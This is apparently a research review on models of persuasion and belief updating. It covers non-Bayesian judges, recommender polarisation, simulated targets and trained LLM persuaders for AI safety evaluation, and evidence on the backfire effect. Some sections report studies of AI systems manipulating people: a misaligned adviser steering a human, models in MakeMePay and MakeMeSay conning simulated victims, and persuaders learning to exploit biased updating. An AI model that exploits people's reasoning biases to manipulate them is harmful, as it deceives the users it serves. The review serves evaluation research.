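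The same column matters for claims about how much harm a misaligned AI could do to the person it advises. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model an AI that knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. The human wants to answer correctly, while the AI wants her to answer "yes" as often as possible. They prove that when the AI chooses its signals only to serve its own goal, the human gets at most 1.5 times as many answers right, on average, as she would without it. If the correct answers are independent of one another, she gains nothing.

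The Bayesian judge is right 70% of the time, as she would be if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. A Bayesian who knows how an adviser selects his evidence never does worse on average by listening to him. But the judge who underweights her prior is right only 54% of the time. So advice from a misaligned AI is at worst useless to people who update as the model assumes, but it can be harmful to people with this well-known bias.

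### When the persuader guesses wrong

The prosecutor can also be wrong about the judge. If he designs his investigation for a Bayesian but the judge keeps a quarter of the weight on her prior, a "guilty" report raises her probability of guilt only to 0.45. She therefore acquits everyone, and his conviction rate is 0% instead of the 60% he expected. If she underweights her prior instead, she convicts the expected 60%, and he loses only the 16 additional percentage points he could have gained.

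Pan and colleagues show how a persuader could exploit this asymmetry to learn the judge's rule. In their example, an online marketplace warns merchants about possible fraud and sees only whether they ship the order or ask for more checks. Each merchant mixes her prior with the Bayesian posterior, in a proportion the marketplace does not know. The algorithm starts with warnings strong enough to work on almost anyone, weakens them in small steps until the merchant stops responding, and then repeats the search with finer steps. A warning slightly stronger than necessary is almost as useful to the marketplace as the ideal one, but a warning slightly too weak has no effect.

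The marketplace's total loss, compared with knowing the merchant's bias from the start, grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of interactions, so it rises by only about a third between a thousand interactions and a million. A chatbot that talks to the same person every day might be able to learn that person's rule in a similar way. However, the proof assumes that the bias never changes and has a form the persuader already knows, which may not be true of real users.

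Timing also matters because, as Kobayashi describes, the beliefs of judges who underweight their priors drift. With α at 0.5, an empty first round moves the judge's belief from 0.30 to 0.40, and the best investigation after that gets convictions in 87% of cases, up from 76% without the empty round. A judge who weighs her prior correctly but overreacts to evidence, with α at 1 and β at 2, also convicts 76% of defendants in a single round, but an empty first round doesn't change her belief. A one-round experiment would find the two judges equally persuadable, even though adding an empty round would raise the conviction rate only for the first.

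### Why no rule makes people easier to persuade in general

Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang showed in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) that the rules can't be ranked in general by how easy judges are to persuade, although in the table judges who underweight their priors seem the easiest and those who backfire the hardest.

They study people who behave as if they worked out the Bayesian posterior and then distorted it in a fixed way, which may depend on the prior. This keeps the prosecutor's problem solvable with a simple graph of the chance of conviction against the Bayesian posterior. For a Bayesian judge, the graph is flat at 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. A straight line from the origin to the top of the jump has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, which is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve. In general, the persuader's best payoff is the height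 at the prior of the lowest concave curve lying on or above the graph. A distortion moves the jump, to 0.57 for the judge who keeps a quarter weight on her prior and to 0.40 for the one who underweights her prior.

Cheng and colleagues summarise a theorem about ranking distortions. Under this theorem, neither of two different distortions is better for the persuader in every persuasion problem if both are invertible, meaning that different Bayesian posteriors always lead to different final beliefs.

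In the original courtroom problem, the judge who is slower to change her mind is harder to persuade, but the prosecutor can do better with her if the payoffs change. Suppose that the judge gives a mild sentence if her belief in guilt is between 0.5 and 0.9 and a harsh one above that, and that the prosecutor wants mild sentences for the guilty and freedom for the innocent. If the judge keeps a quarter weight on her prior, he can reveal the truth. Proof of guilt raises her belief to only 0.825, so she gives every guilty defendant the mild sentence and acquits everyone else. A Bayesian judge who learned the truth would give the guilty the harsh sentence. To keep her belief from exceeding 0.9, the prosecutor has to accuse about one in every 21 innocent people as well.

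Researchers therefore cannot make a forecast safe by picking whichever rule makes people "most persuadable" and treating the result as a worst case, because the worst case depends on what the persuader wants. Cheng and colleagues similarly conclude that an AI trained to persuade under one fixed assumption about people is not guaranteed to do well against people who update differently.

The theory is an imperfect description of real conversations because it assumes the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's investigation works, whereas few people know how a chatbot chose the facts it gave them. The figures of 53%, 60% and 76% therefore show how sensitive a result can be to the rule, and are not estimates of how persuadable anyone is.

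### Recommenders that polarise only some users

People often argue that personalised recommendations polarise users by showing them only what they already agree with. Dandekar and colleagues examined this argument for three simple algorithms, each loosely resembling a well-known recommender.

In their model, users own books, and every book is red or blue. The share of red books in a user's collection represents her opinion. An unbiased user is equally likely to accept a recommendation of either colour. A biased user accepts each colour with a probability equal to its share of her collection. If 70% of her books are red, she accepts 70% of the red recommendations and 30% of the blue ones. An algorithm polarises this user if more than 70% of the recommendations she accepts are red, because her collection then becomes redder.

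All three algorithms take random walks through records of which users own which books. SimpleSALSA picks one of the user's books at random, then a random owner of that book, then a random book belonging to that owner, and recommends it. SimplePPR makes the same walk many times and recommends the book it reaches most often. SimpleICF picks one of the user's books, makes many short walks from that book to other books with the same owners, and recommends the book it reaches most often.

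Dandekar and colleagues prove that SimplePPR polarises every user, while SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarise a user if and only if she is biased. The table shows the results for a user whose books are 70% red, assuming a very large population in which users' shares of red books are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Algorithm | Red share of the books an unbiased user accepts | Red share of the books a biased user accepts |
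|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA moderates the unbiased user, because the walk passes through other people whose collections are more mixed than hers. It recommends the same books to the biased user, but she rejects so many of the blue ones that she ends up more extreme. An auditor who tested this algorithm on simulated users could find that it reduces or increases polarisation, depending on how those users behaved.

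SimplePPR is an exception, since it is polarising whatever the user's bias. Walks from this user's collection are slightly more likely to end at any given red book than at any given blue one. The algorithm always chooses the most frequent endpoint, so this slight difference is enough to make it recommend red books every time. A rule about people therefore does not settle every question about recommenders.

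The same paper has a parallel result for people who influence one another directly. Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the squared differences in opinion between people who are connected. Repeated averaging never increases this total, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. With biased assimilation, the outcome depends on the bias parameter b. Suppose two equally large groups start with opposite opinions, and people are three times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. If b is below 0.5, everyone ends up in the middle. Between 0.5 and 1, the groups keep disagreeing but never reach the extremes, and at 1 or above they end up at opposite extremes.

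Predicting polarisation therefore requires measuring the bias b as well as mapping who talks to whom, or what an algorithm shows to whom. These theorems don't give a value for b. Dandekar and colleagues propose experiments with people to find out how bias and social sorting combine. The book model is also limited because its bias concerns which books a user accepts, and she could fill her shelves with red books without changing any of her beliefs.

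### A recommender that can hardly fail

If recommendations pull users further towards what they already like, as Dean and Morgenstern assume, maximising a user's ratings becomes almost trivial. The recommender only has to find an item that she likes slightly and keep showing it.

Suppose a user's liking for an item starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the step size is 0.1. The paper's formula puts her liking at 0.47 after ten showings and 0.96 after thirty. The recommender did not need to learn what she liked best, because repeatedly showing her an available item changed her tastes to fit it.

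Because high ratings are so easy to get in this model, Dean and Morgenstern argue that the more interesting problem is how to recommend things without changing the user's preferences. Their algorithm mixes items whose effects on her preferences roughly cancel out. It works if the catalogue is varied enough and the algorithm knows her initial preferences. They also give conditions under which a recommender can infer those initial preferences from her reactions, even though every recommendation changes her preferences a little.

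Other rules lead to different advice about the same user. If her tastes were fixed, thirty showings would leave her liking at 0.2, and the recommender would have to look for something better. Dean and Morgenstern note that real users get bored with very similar recommendations. If she did too, repetition would lower her ratings, and a recommender designed to get high ratings would have to vary what it showed. Under mere exposure, the recommender could make her like even an item she disliked at first.

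The assumed rule affects which recommenders look dangerous. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, which they did not test on people, an algorithm optimized for ratings can raise them by narrowing its users' tastes, so there is a good case for limiting it. If users get bored, the same objective favors variety. The proposed remedy also depends on the rule, because a mix of items whose effects cancel out under one rule may not cancel out under another.

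### A script that beats frontier models

Simulated targets raise the same problem. Moore and colleagues compared three: a language model told to play a person, a language model whose prompt also described a network of related beliefs, and their Bayesian network, which updates its beliefs by formula.

They first compared how far each target moved in response to GPT-5 and to a script that only repeated, each turn, that the proposition was true (or false). On a scale from 0 to 1, the unstructured language model moved 0.076 further for the script than for GPT-5, and the language model with the network in its prompt moved 0.098 further. The Bayesian network moved 0.069 less for the script than for GPT-5. This figure is a difference between two persuaders, so it does not mean that the network moved away from what it was told.

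Some cases were extreme. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the unstructured target's belief moved by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5. In the matching conversation with the script, the target's belief moved by 89 points.

Moore and colleagues then ranked the script against five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using 405 simulated conversations for each pairing of persuader and target. The script ranked second of six when the target was the unstructured language model, first when it was the language model with the network in its prompt, and last when it was the Bayesian network. Gemini also looked much less persuasive against the Bayesian network than against the other two targets. A laboratory deciding which of its models was too persuasive to release could therefore reach a different decision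 depending on which target it used.

The targets also differed in how much the direction of the argument mattered. In one example, the language model with the network in its prompt moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when the persuader argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When the persuader argued the opposite, the same target started at 0.99 and did not move. Across matched pairs like this, the average gap between arguing for and arguing against was 0.236 for that target, 0.154 for the unstructured target and 0.077 for the Bayesian network. A researcher who used only the language model with the network in its prompt might conclude that AI is much better at promoting some political causes than others, when the imbalance came from the target.

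The evidence that the Bayesian network is the realistic target is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a language model's ratings. Moore and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how human each target seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100, from transcripts and belief reports. The network scored 81.3, real people scored 80.0, and both language model targets scored about 64. GPT-5.4 could make the same mistakes as the models it was rating, or rate a tidy pattern of updates above a realistic one.

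A more direct test used 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. Moore and colleagues gave each simulated target a real participant's starting beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar ones. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both language models. Using one real person to predict another gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues rightly call this a pilot result, because the gaps are tiny and the test covers a single topic.

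None of the human participants talked to the script, so the comparison does not show which ranking is right for people. The researchers assume that restating a claim does not persuade people, and they built that assumption into the network, which responds to logic, emotion and authority. A bare restatement contains almost none of these. The assumption is plausible for four blunt repetitions in a short chat, but repetition has some effect on people in other settings, and only an experiment could show how much it has here.

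### Training against different kinds of judge

The choice of target matters even more when developers train a persuader against it, because the persuader will learn whatever works on that target. If repetition alone changes the target's beliefs, the persuader could learn to repeat itself.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule matters by training three small language models as prosecutors in their historical London trials. GPT-5-mini played the judge and followed a rule given in its prompt. Each prosecutor's reward was the rise in the judge's belief in guilt. That belief started at 0.5, so the reward could be at most 0.5. One version of each model trained only against judges told to use Bayes' rule, and another trained against judges given a variety of rules.

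The researchers then tried both versions on 100 cases with varied judges. They also ran a test in which the judges used Grether's rule, with α and β estimated from the verdicts in 446 real court sessions. The table shows the average rise in the judge's belief.

| Model | Varied judges, after Bayesian-only training | Varied judges, after varied training | Judges fitted to real verdicts, after Bayesian-only training | Judges fitted to real verdicts, after varied training |
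|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

In tests with varied judges, training on varied judges improved the average belief change by 2.5% to 12% in relative terms, or one to five points of belief. This training had an advantage because the test judges came from much the same mix. That can't fully explain the gains, because Llama and Qwen also did better against Bayesian judges after varied training than after training on Bayesian judges alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest from case studies that these models learned generally useful habits, such as anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence with care.

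With judges fitted to real verdicts, Llama and Qwen raised the judge's belief by about 70% more after varied training, while Mistral did slightly worse. A safety team that tested Llama or Qwen after training it only on ideal reasoners could badly underestimate how persuasive the model would become with a little more training.

These judges are closer to real people than the others, but they are still GPT-5-mini following instructions. The estimates of α and β also depend on a language model's ratings of how strong the evidence was in each case. Cheng and colleagues compared simulated verdicts with real ones in ten of the court sessions. Five of the seven models matched the real verdicts better, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points, when told which values of α and β to use than when given a description of the judge's character in words. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the values. The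 values came from verdicts in those same sessions, so the comparison probably overstates how well the method works.

The "Bayesian" judges also may not have been Bayesian. In separate tests on several language models, Cheng and colleagues found that the order of the evidence affected verdicts even when they told the models to follow Bayes' rule, under which order should make no difference. Some of the gap between the two kinds of training may therefore reflect how GPT-5-mini responds to its instructions.

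The same researchers ran two existing safety tests with different simulated victims. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without revealing this aim. Claude Sonnet 4 posed minimal risk to victims told to update by Bayes' rule, but it had high success rates against others, particularly those told to follow Grether's rule. A test with only Bayesian victims would have missed that risk. GPT-5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B were strong manipulators whichever rule the victims followed, so the choice of rule would have made little difference to conclusions about them.

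## Do people become more convinced when they are contradicted?

If contradicting people made them more convinced, trying to change an opponent's mind by arguing would backfire. The idea goes back at least to 1944, when Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues noticed "boomerangs" in their study of voters in a US presidential campaign. These were people who resented a message and moved the opposite way. A small experiment on students made the idea famous in 2010.

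### Weapons in Iraq

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested whether a correction inside a news story changes factual beliefs. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article that quoted a speech by President George W. Bush about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Randomly chosen students also read a paragraph about a CIA report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons when the US invaded in 2003. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had possessed such weapons but had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived.

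Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' response a "backfire effect". They suggested that people think up arguments against an unwelcome fact, and that those who argue hard enough end up with more reasons for their old view than they had before.

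Each student answered only once, so the results compare two groups and do not show anyone changing her mind. Each group also had only about 16 conservatives, which makes the standard error of the difference roughly 17 percentage points and puts the 32-point gap a little under two standard errors. The result was stronger in a statistical model that used all 130 students and the full five-point scale, but the rise among conservatives still depends on a few people's answers.

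A second round, with 197 students in spring 2006, gave mixed results. Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons test with a shorter statement, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. But a correction about taxes backfired. Among conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw one. A third correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, had no clear effect on liberals. Of the four corrections Nyhan and Reifler reported in detail, two backfired among the people most inclined to hold the false belief, one had no clear effect and one worked.

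Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might have cared less about Iraq by 2006, or that the new wording might have mattered. They found no clear effect of the correction among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight people in that group.

### The search for more cases

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, expected to find backfire on both the left and the right, and wanted to know which issues would trigger it. They showed people misleading statements by politicians, with or without a correction, and then asked about the facts. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, they described results from 8,100 people and 36 topics. Only one topic, again the weapons in Iraq, produced backfire. When they replaced a convoluted question with a simpler one, the backfire disappeared.

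The wording of the statement in the 2005 experiment plausibly mattered because it combined several claims, including that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before the invasion. The correction reported that he had decided to destroy chemical stockpiles in the 1990s, which a hurried reader could take as partial support for the statement. That would not explain why only conservatives responded this way, but it makes the rating a poor measure of whether they believed the weapons had existed.

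Wood and Porter eventually tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people in five experiments, and concluded that none triggered backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People still responded more readily when a correction embarrassed the other political side. Their policy preferences did not change, which fits the gap between beliefs and attitudes that other fact-checking studies have found.

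In a 2015 study, Nyhan and Reifler also found that correcting the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu reduced the intention to get vaccinated among people who were already wary of vaccines. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the test as part of a larger survey and did not find the effect. Even the original result was about intention, and a person can accept that the vaccine does not cause flu and still decide against having it.

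In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) extended the search for backlash from corrections to arguments and evidence about policy. They first measured people's views, then showed them information for or against a policy and estimated the effects separately for supporters and opponents. By their definition, backlash occurs when information in favour of a policy lowers someone's support for it, or information against the policy raises their support.

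Their first experiment surveyed 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence about gun control had little effect on people's preferred policies. On a simpler question about stricter gun laws, evidence against such laws reduced support by about eight percentage points among people who had favoured them.

In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of an increase raised opponents' preferred minimum wage by about $0.60 and supporters' by about $1.40. Two videos against an increase lowered opponents' preferred wage by about $0.70 and supporters' by about $1.70.

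The third experiment used research summaries on the death penalty adapted from Lord and colleagues' 1979 study. Supporters and opponents who read two summaries finding that executions deterred crime believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read two finding that they did not. Attitudes to the death penalty moved less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* later corrected some participant counts and estimates without changing any conclusion.

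Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. The exception was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fact that both sides usually move the same way is part of the case for parallel updating, but it doesn't show that they move equally far.

Average effects cannot rule out backlash in individuals, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered without the message, so researchers can only check whether the average effect is negative in smaller and smaller groups. Guess and Coppock also divided their participants by party, ideology, strength of opinion and how important they found the issue, and found no backlash in any of these groups.

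### A meta-analysis that seemed to find that corrections fail

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to scientific misinformation, with 205 effect sizes from 60,861 people. They reported that attempts to debunk such misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was d = 0.11 across 245 effect sizes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.)

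This average combines how far a correction lowers belief in a false claim with how much of the false belief remains, which is entered as a negative number. Suppose a person's belief in a claim is 20 out of 100 before she hears it, 60 after she hears it and 40 after a correction. The correction removed 20 points and left 20, so the average of +20 and −20 is zero, even though the correction undid half of the claim's effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected to combining the two quantities. When Simmons separated them, the effect of corrections was d = 0.48 and the remaining false belief was d = −0.39.

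In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered that only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities, and that pooling let them use all the data to study which conditions make corrections more effective. They estimated the effect of corrections alone at d = 0.39 and said they had never claimed that corrections have no effect.

However, they also say that a negative pooled average would indicate backfire, which is wrong on the usual definition. If the person in the example had gone from 60 to 50 after the correction, the two quantities would be +10 and −30, with an average of −10, yet the correction would still have lowered her belief. Backfire occurs only when the effect of the correction itself is negative, and the average effect is clearly positive. That average may be somewhat inflated, since Chan and Albarracin found signs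 that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

### Worldview and familiarity

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of backfire with different supposed causes. In worldview backfire, which Nyhan and Reifler described, a correction threatens something a person cares about and she defends it. Familiarity backfire needs no such motive, because people tend to believe claims that sound familiar. A leaflet saying that a vaccine does not alter DNA also repeats the words "vaccine" and "alter DNA", so a reader who later forgets the "not" might believe the myth more than if she had never seen the leaflet.

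Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) report in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* that the evidence for worldview backfire comes entirely from subgroups, which differ from study to study. Tests on politically charged claims have often found no backfire. In both experiments of *Processing political misinformation* (2017), for instance, belief in false political claims stayed lower after an explanation than before it.

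The early evidence for familiarity backfire was weak. The most cited is an unpublished 2007 experiment in which people who read a "myths versus facts" leaflet about vaccines ended up with less favourable attitudes to vaccines than people who never saw it. A published 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues also reported backfire from vaccine myths. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2017 study, asked several questions about each outcome and added a version that listed only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have made backfire more likely. None of the versions increased misconceptions, immediately or a week later. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, the entry on the 2017 study in an online atlas of replications, lists this attempt as a failure to replicate.

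Familiarity backfire should be most likely when people first hear a myth from its correction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) found a small effect of this kind in its first experiment, but its experiments taken together gave little support for it.

One study of corrections to claims that readers had not seen before did find a backfire effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests this may be because the corrections were oddly worded. If someone announces out of nowhere that the new treasurer has not stolen any money, listeners will wonder why anyone needed to say so. They may then become more suspicious of the treasurer because of what the remark implies, not because the accusation has become familiar.

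### How a bad question can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that many of the scattered positive results arise because people answer some questions inconsistently and researchers mistake the inconsistency for a response to the correction.

Suppose that 100 people all have a settled belief of 5 in some claim, on a scale from 0 to 10, but their answers vary because the question is vague. On any given day, a quarter of them answer 3, half answer 5 and a quarter answer 7. Three weeks later they answer again, and their second answers don't depend on their first. The table shows their average second answers with no correction and with a correction that lowers everyone's settled belief by one point.

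| First answer | People | Average second answer without a correction | Average second answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 25 | 5 | 4 |

The correction worked on everyone who first answered 3, even though their answers rose by a point afterward. They had answered 3 on a day when their answers happened to be low, so their next answer was likely to be closer to their usual one. This is called regression to the mean. Without the correction, their answers would have risen by two points. Unless there is a control group to show this, the one-point rise looks like backfire.

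Swire-Thompson and colleagues ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 participants, that included a control group who read no corrections. People rated 21 false claims, then rated them again three weeks after the others had read corrections. In the first experiment, an average of 13% of people raised their belief in a claim by two or more points after a correction, but 24% did so without one. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Corrections did not make such increases significantly more common for any claim.

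People most often moved the wrong way on claims that the control group answered least consistently. The correlation between this consistency and the rate of apparent backfire was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. How important people found a claim did not predict backfire. Contrary to the worldview account, stronger initial belief did not make backfire more likely. Unfamiliar claims seemed more prone to it, but people also answered questions about them less consistently, and with 21 claims it is hard to separate the two explanations.

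Regression to the mean cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's original result, because they measured each participant's belief only once. But that measurement was a single question, and random variation in the answers can produce large differences between small groups. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that half of the measures in the literature used a single question, but 81% of the reported cases of backfire came from such measures.

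### The best evidence that backfire happens

The strongest real-world evidence comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), in which Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that shared messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

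This was a randomised experiment in a natural setting, and it lasted much longer than a typical survey. The cause of the change is harder to identify, because a month of posts from the other party's leaders contains insults and constant reminders of which positions belong to which party, as well as arguments. The experiment shows that exposure to political opponents can push some people further from their opponents' views, but not that arguing against a particular belief strengthens that belief.

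In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) tested the effects of argument and insult separately. They asked Americans to name a political issue they cared about deeply, then had GPT-3, a language model, write arguments tailored to each person's position. Letting participants name the issue answers the complaint that earlier studies used issues people cared too little about to defend their views.

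In the first two experiments, short opposing arguments either had no detectable effect or made people slightly less certain. In the third, a passionate but civil paragraph against people's views weakened their agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale. In the fourth, Velez and Liu asked the model for emotionally charged attacks, and people who read them became more willing to defend their position in public and make sacrifices for it, by just under 0.2 points on each measure.

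The fourth experiment changed both the tone and the measure of attitudes, so Velez and Liu ran a fifth that compared the two tones directly. The civil argument made people less willing to defend their view. The hostile one again made them more willing to make sacrifices for it, but this time had no clear effect on their willingness to defend it. This is good evidence that insults can harden an attitude, but weaker evidence that they make people more convinced, because someone who has been insulted may want to stand up for her side without being any surer that it is right.

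That reaction would also fit research on reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Reactance could reasonably explain some failures of health advice, but it is easy to invoke after the fact. In *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, a health label attributed to a credible source increased sales at a hospital, but only at one machine and only among people paying by card. The researchers give reactance as one of three possible explanations, but a result this inconsistent could also be due to chance.

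Nyhan no longer thinks that backfire explains why false political beliefs last. In *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but that the improvement fades or is undone when politicians and the media repeat the claim. False belief should therefore fall after a correction and then climb back, whereas under backfire it should rise straight away. A researcher who surveyed people only once, months later, would miss the initial fall. Nyhan and Reifler have since turned to comparing kinds of correction, as in *Corrections vs. Prebunking* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2023), which deals with false claims of election fraud.

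### Rejecting a message, distrusting its source and moving away

Much of the disagreement about backfire comes from using the word for reactions that affect belief differently. Velez and Liu asked people to write down their thoughts about each argument. About 9% of the comments were disparaging when the arguments supported the person's view and 25% when they opposed it, yet those who read opposing arguments did not become more extreme. People can criticize an argument and still keep their original view, or even move slightly toward the other side.

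In the earlier formulas, rejecting a message means giving it a weight of zero. A woman who gives a claim a 0.20 chance of being true and rejects a message supporting it stays at 0.20. To show backfire, a researcher has to find that her estimate fell below 0.20. An angry comment, a low rating of the argument or a refusal to read on is not enough.

Distrust of a source can lead a reader to ignore its message or to move away from it. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.20. If she thinks the source would be equally likely to make the claim whether or not it was true, her belief doesn't change. If she thinks the source is deceptive, and would make the claim with probability 0.6 if it were false and 0.4 if it were true, the likelihood ratio is two thirds and Bayes' rule lowers her probability to 0.14. She has moved away from the message without any motive to protect her view. Nyhan and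 Reifler argued that distrust of the media could not explain their result, because people who distrust a source should ignore it. That holds only if people think the source is uninformative rather than misleading. In their 2006 experiments, however, labelling the article as from Fox News or *The New York Times* made no detectable difference.

People may also change what they say without changing what they think. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* describes a model in which people want to express their true attitudes but also want to avoid looking extreme compared with others. In the model, learning what others think can push a person's stated attitude in the opposite direction. The paper also cites experiments in which information about the health effects of climate change made Republicans less supportive of climate policy. A survey that records only stated support cannot show whether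 their private views changed too.

Some researchers use "backfire" even more loosely, for any unwanted side effect. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) uses it for cases where videos about manipulation techniques made viewers less confident at spotting manipulation or more willing to share some manipulative posts. These effects are weak evidence of what happens to a belief when someone argues against it.

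### A poor default and a possible exception

The evidence does not support assuming that an average person who reads a civil correction or argument will backfire, meaning become more convinced of their original view. Researchers tested for backfire on dozens of issues, often choosing those most likely to produce it, and mostly found that people moved towards the evidence. The chatbot conversations that moved people who had initially disagreed are further evidence against backfire. Most of these tests used a single message and American participants who were paid to read it attentively, so they are less informative about long exposure or people who are free to stop reading.

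Backfire remains plausible as a rare exception, but it would barely affect a forecast of average opinion. If 95 people in 100 move ten points towards a message and five move ten points away, the average shift is nine points instead of ten. Those five people could still matter a great deal to a study of extremism.

A model that includes the exception, in which people move away from a source's view, should trigger it under the right conditions. In the formulas of Hązła and colleagues and of Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, people move away because their opinion is opposed, or strongly opposed, to the source's, and neither formula has a term for tone. Yet Velez and Liu found that civil arguments softened even deeply held views, while hostile ones could harden them.

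## Do people give more weight to evidence that suits them?

People tend to think a study is better when it supports what they already believe. This doesn't show that such studies change their minds more, and the most famous experiment on the subject did not properly measure how much people's beliefs changed.

### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people with opposing opinions respond to the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one that it did not. One compared murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

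After reading a short summary of each result, the students rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read the details, some criticisms and the replies to them. Finally, they rated the study's quality and how convincing it was, and rated the change in their views again.

In the third experiment of their paper on backlash, Guess and Coppock gave 118 people the same mixture of studies and asked them the same questions. The table shows the average ratings from both experiments.

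| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty after both | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing and reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened that view. Lord and colleagues concluded that people who disagree can end up disagreeing more after seeing the same evidence.

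Guess and Coppock reproduced these results but reject that conclusion. All 48 students read both studies, so there was no comparison group to show what they would have said after reading something else. The students also had to judge how their own views had changed, which meant remembering what they used to think. A supporter who doesn't remember may use her answer to show which side she is on.

Suppose she reports a change of +4 after reading two studies that found deterrence, +2 after one that found it and one that found none, and 0 after two that found none. Her answer falls whenever an unfavourable study replaces a favourable one, so she is responding to the evidence in the normal direction. Someone who saw only the +2 would think that mixed evidence had made her more extreme. Guess and Coppock found this kind of pattern when they randomly assigned people to read different combinations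 of studies and compared their responses. Supporters and opponents both shifted in the direction of the evidence, even on the self-reported measure.

Other researchers repeated the 1979 experiment but measured attitudes before and after, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of them found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), however, found polarisation when participants reported how their views on capital punishment had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does polarise people, but infrequently. They distinguished polarisation from cases in which people with no clear view form one.

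### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that an argument usually moves people with opposed views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The evidence comes from randomised survey experiments on many policy issues, in which opinions typically shift by around five percentage points.

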